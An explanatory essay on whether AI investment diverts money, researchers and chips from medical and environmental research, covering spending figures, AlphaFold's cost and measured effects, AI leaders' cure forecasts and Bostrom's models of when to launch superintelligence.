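# Does Spending on AI Delay Medical and Environmental Progress?

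## What opportunity cost means and how much is spent

In 2026 five American technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment, much of it to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments and charities spend far less on medical research, clean-energy research and nature conservation. Critics argue that AI spending draws money, skilled people and computers away from those fields and so delays cures and environmental repair. Others expect AI to achieve these goals sooner than any other approach would, because it can speed up research. Still others doubt that the money would have gone to medicine or the environment, since a company that decides against a data centre may return the cash to its shareholders. The dispute is about what economists call opportunity cost.

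### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of using a resource for one purpose is the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose a nurse spends a free Saturday painting a fence. She could have worked an extra shift for $150 or gone to the lake, which she valued at $60. Painting the fence cost her $150, in addition to the paint. The $150 and $60 are not added together, because she could not have done both. If the hospital had no shift to offer that day, the cost would be $60.

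People often forget both points when they talk about AI. A list of everything that $800 billion could buy, such as vaccines, forests and wind farms, adds up alternatives that nobody could have had together. And an alternative counts only if it was really open. Economists use the word "counterfactual" for what would have happened otherwise, which here means what the same money, people or machines would have done without the AI boom. Marcin Marciniak, a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, writes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) that opportunity cost requires someone to compare an AI project with realistic alternatives by their social return. It does not imply that every AI project displaces a demonstrably better one. Social return is the total benefit to society per dollar, including benefits that the spender does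 not capture. A drug company, for example, keeps only part of what a new antibiotic is worth to the people it cures.

We can't say whether AI spending delays medical and environmental progress without specifying the alternative. The alternative to a data centre might be a share buyback, an ordinary cloud-computing centre, a tax that pays for cancer research, or a better data centre. Marciniak gives an example of the last kind from Chile. In 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre near Santiago because the assessment had left out the effect of climate change on the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and announced a new one with air cooling. The choice there was between two data centres, so the opportunity cost of the first design was whatever the second would have saved.

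Spending in one area can reduce spending in others by raising interest rates or using up scarce inputs, an effect known as crowding out. If technology companies borrow enough, a hospital or a wind-farm developer may pay more for its own loan, a possibility the Boston College economist Aleksandar Tomic raised in an interview with Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez of *Fortune*. But if a company buys chips with profits that would otherwise have sat in the bank, other projects need not shrink. The displaced share is the fraction of AI spending that reduces other spending instead of adding to the total, and nearly all of the dispute about money depends on its size.

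Opportunity cost can be judged in total or at the margin. The total question is whether the world would be better off if the AI boom had never happened. The marginal question is whether the next dollar or the next chemist would do more good elsewhere, and it can have a different answer. The first AI tools for biology may have been worth many times their cost, while the latest data centre may be worth less than another cancer trial. The same distinction applies to research budgets. The International Energy Agency's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) reports that the most complete evaluations of US public energy research found benefits at least three times the costs, and several hundred dollars for each dollar spent on geothermal, wind and building efficiency. Because these are averages over decades of past programmes, including the great successes, they are good evidence that public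 energy research has paid off but much weaker evidence of what the next billion dollars would earn.

### Money, people and compute

The AI boom uses money, skilled people and compute, which is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The supply of money is the most flexible because firms can borrow abroad, cut dividends or spend cash they were holding, so an extra dollar for AI is not automatically a dollar less for something else. But a machine-learning researcher who joins a chatbot company cannot also model proteins at a university during the same working week, and training a replacement takes years. Skilled trades can be scarce too. *Video Now Available*, a summary of a conference session from the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports that the economist Shane Greenstein listed data-centre electricians, chip fabrication and gas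 generators among the things in short supply.

Compute lies somewhere between money and experienced researchers. Chip factories can make only so many advanced processors in a year, so in the short run a chip that one company buys is one that a university or drug firm does not get. Over several years, high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories. Chips are also unusually flexible, since one that serves a chatbot this month can run a biology model the next. The displaced share therefore need not be the same for all three resources. It could be low for money and high for experienced researchers, so measuring it for one does not settle the question for the others.

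### What "AI spending" covers

The phrase lumps together things with very different bearings on medicine and the environment:

- data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, with their power and cooling equipment;
- training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, by adjusting them on enormous amounts of data;
- running chatbots and other finished products for their users, which engineers call inference;
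- scientific AI, built for a research task such as predicting the shapes of proteins;
- safety research, which tries to make models reliable and controllable.

These categories overlap. Companies own data centres and use them for training and inference. Scientific AI and safety research need some of the same machines, but they consist largely of people's work. Companies' capital-spending totals are not broken down by use, so they do not show how much of the boom might help medicine directly. Even a breakdown at the time of purchase would soon become inaccurate, because companies can easily switch chips from one use to another.

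It is much clearer what the money physically buys. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, sets out the cost of a typical large campus for training AI. The campus draws 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use. The building costs about $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion, and substations and grid connections add about $0.4 billion. The computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion, assuming that 70 per cent of the capacity (140 megawatts) holds AI chips at $40 million per megawatt. The total is $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for hardware and one-third for buildings and power. Greenstein's figures for a 150-megawatt centre show a similar split, with $2–4 billion for the shell and $5–15 billion for hardware, plus running costs of nearly $500 million a year.

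Most of the money, then, goes to construction and hardware rather than research. Figures for 2024 show the rough proportions. The four largest cloud and internet companies spent just over $200 billion on capital projects that year, according to *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026). Private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was $33.9 billion, according to Stanford University figures cited by Marciniak, and AI companies spend a good part of what they raise on computing too. This matters for the comparison with medicine because a dollar withheld from a data centre frees concrete, electrical equipment and chips, not a dollar's worth of scientists.

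### The scale

*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), gives the broadest measure of the boom in the United States. It puts spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Not all of that is due to AI, because Americans were buying servers and network equipment long before chatbots. Furman's simulation counts only the spending above the 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the boom amounts to perhaps $440 billion a year.

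That is still very large by historical standards. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that railway building took 2.4 per cent of American GDP a year between 1865 and 1890, the interstate highways 1.6 per cent and the telecoms boom around 2000 0.8 per cent. The March 2026 draft of the paper projected that AI spending would average 2.8 per cent from 2025 to 2032. By September the projection had risen to 3.6 per cent, according to the summary in Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026).

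Figures for company spending usually come from what the firms tell their investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the 2026 spending plans of Amazon ($220 billion), Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion), Meta (up to $145 billion) and SpaceX (up to $88 billion), which now includes the AI company xAI.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest public funder of medical research in the United States. Congress gave it $48.7 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) shows that this total includes $1.5 billion for ARPA-H, a separate agency within NIH for ambitious health projects, and omits two small funds. Without ARPA-H and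 with those two funds, NIH has $47.5 billion.

Conservation spending is harder to measure. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) tracks spending on "nature-based solutions", a broad category that includes sustainable farming and some wastewater treatment as well as nature reserves. UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) gives a world total of $220 billion in 2023. Of that, governments spent $82.2 billion domestically on biodiversity and landscape protection, the part closest to conservation in the ordinary sense. Even this figure is an estimate, because UNEP applies a fixed percentage to each category of government budget, using the same percentages for every country.

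| Spending | Amount | Year | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data-centre build-out | about $840 billion a year (2.5% of GDP) | late 2026 | buildings, computers and communications equipment | Furman |
| Capital spending of five technology companies | up to $828 billion | 2026 | company plans, in all countries | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| US National Institutes of Health | $48.7 billion | fiscal 2026 | public medical research, with ARPA-H | BioCentury |
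| World public energy research | $55 billion | 2025 (estimate) | government research budgets | IEA |
| World conservation spending | $82.2 billion | 2023, in 2024 dollars | governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes | UNEP |

### Why the table misleads

The American build-out spends as much as NIH's whole annual budget in about three weeks, but this comparison is almost no evidence of whether AI delays cures.

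The rows are hard to compare because they hold different kinds of money. Capital spending buys assets that a company will own for years and expects its customers to pay for. A research budget pays mostly for people's time, and for results that anyone may use. Venture capital, which is absent from the table but common in newspaper comparisons, buys shares in young companies. The same dollar can also be counted in more than one category. For example, an investor puts it into an AI start-up, the start-up uses it to rent computers from Amazon, and Amazon uses it to buy more chips. Marciniak warns that comparisons across these categories can exaggerate how exceptional AI investment is.

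The figures also cover different spending. The first two rows overlap heavily, so adding them together would double-count. Furman counts what is built inside the United States, whoever pays. The company plans include buildings abroad and ordinary business needs, such as Amazon's warehouses, and they can miss data centres that outside investors own and lease to the technology firms. That omission is significant because Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will fund more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the largest companies' extra computing needs will require between 2025 and 2028.

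The ratio also depends on which row is used for comparison. Spending on building data centres is about fifteen times public spending on energy research. Companies spent another $160 billion on energy research in 2024, by the IEA's count, and including that lowers the ratio to about four. It would be fairer to compare data centres with power stations, grids and hospitals, where spending also goes to buildings and equipment.

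The fact that AI spending is much larger than medical or environmental funding does not show that one limits the other. Congress sets the NIH budget each year. The Congressional Research Service calculates that NIH's purchasing power peaked in 2003, long before the present AI boom, and that the 2026 budget is still about 10 per cent below that peak. Conservation was also short of money in 2023, when UNEP estimates that $7.3 trillion went into activities that directly damage nature, including $2.4 trillion in public subsidies for things like fossil fuels and farming. Comparing conservation funding with that figure instead of data-centre spending would suggest a different cause. Evidence that AI is responsible would need to trace its effect on money or people, such as a lender who raised rates, a fund that switched sectors or a chemist who changed jobs. Furman documents a recent slip in other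 private investment as a share of American GDP, but the decline alone does not show what caused it.

### From laboratory to approved drug

Medical research funding also takes a long time to produce new medicines. Researchers usually start with a target, often a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They refine the molecule and test it in cells and animals. If regulators allow trials in people, Phase 1 tests safety and dose, typically in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 looks for the first signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, often thousands. The company then submits its results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug. The whole process commonly takes ten years or more, and most drugs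 that enter Phase 1 are never approved.

Scientific AI has mostly been used at the start of this sequence. People call a drug "AI-discovered" when AI helped find or design its target or molecule, though there is no agreed threshold for how much help is enough. Whether this help brings a cure sooner depends on the bottleneck, the slowest step in a process, which limits the gain from speeding up the others. The cost of delay is the harm that occurs because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, a two-year delay leads to 20,000 more deaths, and a tool that brings the drug forward by two years prevents as many.

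## The case that AI takes resources from medicine and the environment

Some critics object that rich societies spend heavily on AI while underfunding work on climate change and disease. Others accept AI itself but object that companies build chatbots when they could build tools for biologists and physicists. The two objections need separate treatment because comparing AI with solar farms takes different evidence from comparing chatbots with scientific AI.

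### AI spending and unfunded climate goals

Richard Murphy, a British accountant and tax campaigner, made the complaint about priorities in *Will we ever choose to address climate change?*, a May 2026 post on his blog, Tax Research UK. He cites a *Financial Times* report that the largest technology companies were committing about $725 billion to AI infrastructure that year. He compares this with a United Nations estimate that emerging and developing countries other than China need to spend $2.3–2.5 trillion a year by 2030 to meet climate goals, about four times what they invest now. On these figures, one year of AI spending would cover roughly 40 per cent of the annual shortfall. Companies found the money within months because they expected a profit, and Murphy concludes that "there is no shortage of money". In his view, governments that say they can't afford climate action are choosing not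 to take it.

Murphy also explains that investors fund AI because they want private returns, and AI promises them monopoly profits and control of data. Clean air and a stable climate benefit everyone, so they are hard to charge for. He wants governments to invest directly in energy, housing and nature restoration, and to restrict high-carbon activities by law.

The usual reply is that the $725 billion is private money, which parliaments cannot reallocate. Murphy's own explanation strengthens this reply, because if investors avoid climate projects over low returns, they would still avoid them after an AI crash. The post is good evidence that companies can quickly raise enormous sums when they expect customers to pay them back, but very weak evidence that AI took the money from climate projects. Murphy's remedy also doesn't require anyone to spend less on AI, since he thinks a government that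 issues its own currency can create the money it needs. Many of the countries in his comparison would find that hard because they buy turbines and solar panels abroad and must pay in dollars, so richer governments would have to provide much of the funding.

Murphy names "real resources and political choice" as the true constraints. If a government creates money to insulate houses when every electrician is busy, it mostly pushes up electricians' wages. But he also writes that "we are not short of engineers, materials, or financial capacity", and if that is right, data centres are not holding up the climate transition. The case against AI is stronger if engineers are scarce, because climate work then has to take them from other projects, and data centres are an obvious candidate. There is some evidence of scarcity in electricity grids. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence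 in Big Tech*, cites a Greater London Authority report that links delays in house-building to areas where data centres compete for grid connections. This shows that AI can displace other projects, but not that it displaces clean energy.

The reply that AI is funded with private money also fails wherever governments help to pay. A tax concession for a data centre reduces the revenue available for hospitals. Marciniak argues that authorities should compare the expected benefits of AI projects with those of other uses of the support, and disclose who bears the risk if an investment fails.

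### Chatbots in place of scientific tools

The best-known statement of the other complaint comes from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google. In August 2025 he told the *Guardian* that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind and responsible for Google's chatbot, Gemini, but he has since stepped aside, according to Time's *Inside Google DeepMind's Reshuffle After CEO Demis Hassabis Steps Aside* (2026).

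In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, the journalist Cleo Abram read the remark back to Demis Hassabis in April 2026 and asked what the world had gained and lost. He described his earlier plan, in which the best scientists would have worked together towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The effort would have resembled CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. The scientists would have made sure they understood each step, even if that took a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, narrower systems like AlphaFold would have delivered cures, materials and energy sources.

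He said it went differently because language turned out to be much easier for machines than anyone expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the laboratories ended up in a "ferocious commercial pressure race". He also credited the race with faster progress, public access to systems only three to six months behind the laboratories' best, and millions of users who expose faults that internal testing misses.

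Critics quote Hassabis because he is an insider with a Nobel Prize, but his complaint is mainly about haste. He did not say that chatbots had taken money from medicine, and he told Abram that he was still building specialised scientific systems. Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, reported that Hassabis predicted in the *Guardian* interview itself that AI's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh the energy it uses. "Maybe cured cancer or something like that" was an offhand remark, not an estimate of what the world lost.

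The essayist Philipp Dubach, in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, turns the remark into an argument about opportunity cost. He thinks the chatbot era "ate the oxygen" of AI for science, and that as a result some drug programmes don't exist and some materials haven't been found. His main evidence is AlphaFold, which he presents as a cheap system that did more for science than chatbots costing hundreds of times as much. His argument therefore depends on whether that account of AlphaFold is accurate.

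### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, put the cost at $100,000 or more per protein. Since the 1970s, laboratories have solved about 130,000 distinct structures, less than 0.1 per cent of the proteins with known sequences.

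AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If a change at one position in the chain tends to accompany a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, combines many such clues and produces coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score for each part of the structure. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they have solved.

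Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict protein structures, using structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Scores run to 100, and the assessors regard 90 as equal to an experimental result. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. Its developers, Jumper and colleagues (2021), report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its accuracy drops sharply when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also does much worse on proteins that take their shape from contact with other chains.

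In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold and 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. A year later it released more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. Hassabis told Abram that his team had planned a server to which scientists would send one protein at a time, until he calculated how long it would take to predict them all. At ten seconds per protein, one machine would have needed about 63 years, so Google could finish in one year with enough machines. He says more than three million scientists now use AlphaFold. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 35,000 papers cite it, which is a narrower measure of use.

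### What it cost

Dubach estimates that AlphaFold cost less than $1 million to train, on 128 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for about 11 days at $32 an hour each. Those inputs give $1.08 million. He also counts twice as many chips as were used, because Jumper and colleagues report using 128 cores and each chip has two. With 64 chips, a run would cost about $540,000 at his price.

The team needed six training runs, however. It trained a preliminary model, used it to predict the shapes of some 356,000 proteins, and then trained five versions of the final model on those predictions mixed with real structures. If all six runs took the full 11 days, they would cost about $3.2 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

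The general-purpose models cost far more to train. Dubach gives $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, roughly 24 and 59 times the higher AlphaFold figure. His figures for GPT-4.5 are less reliable because they conflict. He puts its training run at over $500 million, but he also writes that the $2.3 billion OpenAI spent on running its models in 2024 was 15 times what it spent on training GPT-4.5, which implies about $150 million. He is right that OpenAI spent more in a day on running its models than DeepMind did on training AlphaFold, since $2.3 billion a year is about $6.3 million a day.

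These comparisons leave out the cost of the experiments that produced the training data. At $100,000 each, 130,000 structures would cost $13 billion, much of it public money. DeepMind could train AlphaFold so cheaply because laboratories had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank. Few other fields have a comparable archive, so building similar systems for them may first require more laboratory funding.

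Dubach makes a far larger mistake when he compares AI with public science. He puts the "entire US federal science budget" at $3.3 billion a year and concludes that the big technology companies spend 75 times as much on AI, or $250 billion. NIH's budget alone is $48.7 billion. The companies spend about five times that, and the ratio to all federal science is lower still, because the government also funds the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Energy's laboratories. Another of his comparisons understates the gap. He writes that the $320 million first round of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, is less than Meta spends on AI infrastructure in a week. It is less than Meta's capital spending in a single day, if the company spends the full $145 billion it has planned for 2026.

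### What AlphaFold has done for research

AlphaFold has given biologists ideas to test. Hill and Stein describe the work of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that a protein on the egg was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a little-known sperm protein, which led the team to suspect that it joined two other sperm proteins to form the part that the egg protein recognises. Laboratory experiments then supported the idea.

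Measuring the effect across a whole field is harder. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) from the Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy. The study traced links to AlphaFold through five million publications, patents and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold deposited experimental structures at a rate 45–49 per cent higher than a baseline of other structural biologists, but they published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical research, yet these researchers received no more clinical citations than others. The lab's later article, *AI and science are colliding*, calls the effect on applied work "moderate and mixed".

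All of these are associations. Well-funded laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first and might have deposited more structures without it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson concede that they cannot rule this out. They also count a citation as use, which probably overstates how many people rely on the tool.

Hill and Stein avoid part of this problem by comparing proteins instead of people. They studied about 570,000 proteins that biologists consider important, of which only 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for those 8 per cent but were entirely new for the rest. After July 2021, research on the unsolved proteins rose relative to research on the solved ones, by 15 to 40 per cent, as expected if the predictions helped. Some of that difference may be attention shifting from one group to the other, so total research may have grown by less.

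Hill and Stein found no increase over three years in experiments testing whether potential drugs attach to the proteins whose structures had been newly predicted. Their data came from a public database and are noisy, and drug companies keep much of this work private. Still, the result fits what Hassabis told Abram, that a protein's structure is only a small part of discovering a drug. He also expected dozens of drugs developed with AlphaFold's help to emerge within a few years.

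Hill and Stein also found that laboratories kept solving structures at almost the same rate as before, which is hard to reconcile with a 45 per cent boost for AlphaFold's users. Either the users were too few to change the total or they were already the more productive laboratories. Hill and Stein cite a study by Yu (2026) in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so the second reason probably explains at least part of the discrepancy. Experimenters do use the predictions, mainly as a starting point for interpreting their own data. Among newly solved structures with no similar experimental structure to work from, more than half used an AlphaFold template by the end of the period, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*.

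Even in the study of proteins, AlphaFold has a strong rival in cryo-electron microscopy, which takes images of frozen proteins and grew out of academic work on instruments, not out of an AI company. According to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), cryo-electron microscopy changed experimental practice across structural biology. AlphaFold's early influence was mostly among computational researchers, although AlphaFold also revived questions that others had nearly abandoned. The best alternative use of money spent on chatbots may sometimes be scientific instruments.

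This evidence supports part of Dubach's case. A tool that cost a few million dollars to train seems to have made thousands of neglected proteins easier to study, and DeepMind might have built more like it if it had not turned its attention to chatbots. But Hill and Stein found no effect on early drug research in the first three years, so nobody can yet estimate how many patients, if any, went untreated because DeepMind did not build more such tools.

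### Whether chatbots pay for science

Defenders of the commercial race answer that chatbots pay for the laboratories that also do science. In Dubach's account of their case, Google's profits, which he puts at $132 billion, fund DeepMind, and Gemini's revenue helps to justify the research budget. A famous precedent is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where income from phone calls funded the invention of the transistor.

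He replies that DeepMind already had funding. Google's search advertising paid for years of research with no product in sight, and AlphaFold 2 appeared two years before ChatGPT. He adds that Bell Labs did its greatest work while AT&T was a regulated monopoly. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984 and it faced competition, the lab's research staff fell from about 1,300 to 500 by 2002.

The dates show that chatbots did not pay for AlphaFold, but not what would have happened after 2022 if Google had stayed out of the chatbot race. Chatbots compete with search engines, so without one Google might have had less advertising income to spend on biology. DeepMind's scientific work also continued. Dubach's own list of its achievements includes two systems released after ChatGPT: GNoME, which predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, and AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in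 DNA. Figures for DeepMind's spending on science before and after 2023 would help to settle the matter, but Dubach gives none.

Commercial AI also supports science outside the companies. Marciniak notes that cloud providers give university researchers credits for free computing time, which let them use tools they could not otherwise afford. But the credits may steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform.

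Chatbots and scientific tools share a model architecture, which is a lot to have in common, though Dubach writes that they share "almost nothing else". Jumper and colleagues also trained AlphaFold partly by hiding pieces of its input and making the network fill them in, a method researchers had developed for language. General-purpose models now do research themselves. DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, which writes and improves computer programs, on top of Gemini. By Dubach's account, AlphaEvolve has recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's total compute. This research is useful, although Google benefits first and patients may never notice.

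His argument about data centres is stronger. Companies are building them mainly to answer chatbot queries, and scientific AI needs only a tiny part of them. Jumper and colleagues report that a single graphics processor predicts the shape of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute. If science needs so few chips, it does not need the data-centre boom, but chatbots are probably not depriving it of chips either.

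Dubach more or less accepts this when he writes that "the bottleneck for AI for science was never money". He thinks people are scarce, because the engineers who might have built the next AlphaFold are tuning chatbots instead. Hassabis is the clearest example, since after ChatGPT appeared, Google put him in charge of all its AI, including consumer products he had previously spent little time on.

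## The case that AI is the fastest route to cures and clean energy

Some AI developers and philosophers disagree with the critics. They think that if AI can produce cures faster than any other kind of research, building it too slowly is the greater mistake, because people will die waiting for those cures. Their argument combines a forecast of how quickly AI could advance medicine with an estimate of the harm caused by each year of delay.

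### Decades of biology in a few years

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei forecast that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Amodei has researched biology and neuroscience and now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He calls his predictions guesses that could easily be wrong.

The five to ten years begin only when what Amodei calls powerful AI exists. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In 2024 he thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026 or might take much longer. He uses the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on AI's risks.

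Amodei thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are methods for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He guesses that a much larger supply of talented researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he gives several reasons. A tiny number of people make them, and often the same people make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Most don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. Successful projects often began as small efforts that few people believed in, which he takes as a sign that ingenuity matters more than large budgets.

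The point about budgets is the most relevant to opportunity cost. If biology does not lack money, smarter researchers would produce more breakthroughs than a bigger medical research budget, and AI could supply those researchers.

Amodei's reasons are weaker than they look, because missed opportunities are easy to see in hindsight. Biologists recognised CRISPR as a bacterial immune system partly by matching its sequences against databases of viral DNA, which were tiny in the 1980s. The people who make several discoveries may also have the best equipment. The arithmetic also depends on all of biology speeding up. If major discoveries account for half of progress and only they come ten times as fast, biology would move five and a half times as fast, and ten years would contain 55 years of progress, at the bottom of his range. Amodei answers that nearly everything else in medicine follows from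 the big discoveries, so it would speed up too.

He concedes that intelligence has considerable limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data are often missing, and living things are too complicated to predict. He is therefore very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year. He expects clinical trials to remain slower than he would like, but he thinks much of the delay comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which worked very well, in nine months.

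If all this happens, Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, which is more than his own figures support. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, 50 to 100 years of progress would cut them by 64 to 87 per cent, and a 95 per cent cut would take nearly 150 years.

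Amodei gives climate change and clean energy a single paragraph. He expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and laboratory-grown meat until cutting emissions becomes far cheaper, though he accepts that technology is not the only obstacle. He doesn't estimate a rate of discovery or explain what slows energy research, so this part of the case is little more than an expectation. Public energy research, which competes with AI for some of the same engineers, does have a record of repaying its costs several times over.

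### How the laboratories restated the forecast in 2026

In August 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years, according to *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (The News International, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock-market listing. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026).

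The date fits the 2024 essay, whose faster scenario put the cures between 2031 and 2036. But the essay was more cautious than the shorter version investors heard. Amodei wrote that some rare cancers would probably persist and that doctors might never reverse the damage in people who already had Alzheimer's.

Hassabis, who still heads Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, is about as optimistic. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away, having said three to five a few months earlier. He expects people to feel the benefits first in their health, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. He has also suggested that AI could cut the time it takes to develop a drug from about ten years to months or even weeks. Yet in December he acknowledged at the Massachusetts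 Institute of Technology that scarce drug data and slow clinical trials hold back AI medicines, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). Since even a quick trial takes months, the estimate of weeks can only apply to designing a drug.

Some early evidence supports the claim about discoveries. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Claude found a molecular machine that may work as a new gene-editing mechanism. Amodei's argument relies on discoveries of this sort, although one possible example can't establish a tenfold rate.

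Many doctors reject the timetable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, is among those who call it impossible. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told the *Wall Street Journal* that his company had tested about 50 AI firms on a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. This is good evidence about the tools those firms were selling, but weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which concerns a system that can do everything a biologist does.

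### What each year of waiting costs

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei talked about his father, for whom a new treatment came too late (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom has spent more than twenty years on the general problem of lives lost when technology is delayed, and his conclusion depends heavily on whose lives he counts.

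Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should accept almost any delay that makes extinction less likely. Delay still matters a great deal, because an advanced civilisation could settle other stars and support enormous numbers of people. By his most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion future human lives. Extinction risk matters more because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1 per cent of the total, and so would a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction.

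The answer changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. People alive today would not survive a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that holders of this view must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age during a delay.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom's simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. Building it therefore raises life expectancy if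 (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance of failure, so x can be as high as 97 per cent.

Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400-year figure. If AI medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would put the limit on acceptable risk at 33 per cent.

In a second model, people can delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, but people keep dying at the current rate, assumed to be 2.5 per cent a year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate today, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. Under these assumptions, someone who started from a 50 per cent risk should wait nine years,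 someone who started from 20 per cent should wait eight months, and someone who started below 19 per cent should launch immediately. Bostrom shows that discounting future years of life, or being averse to gambles, usually lengthens the wait, but rarely by decades.

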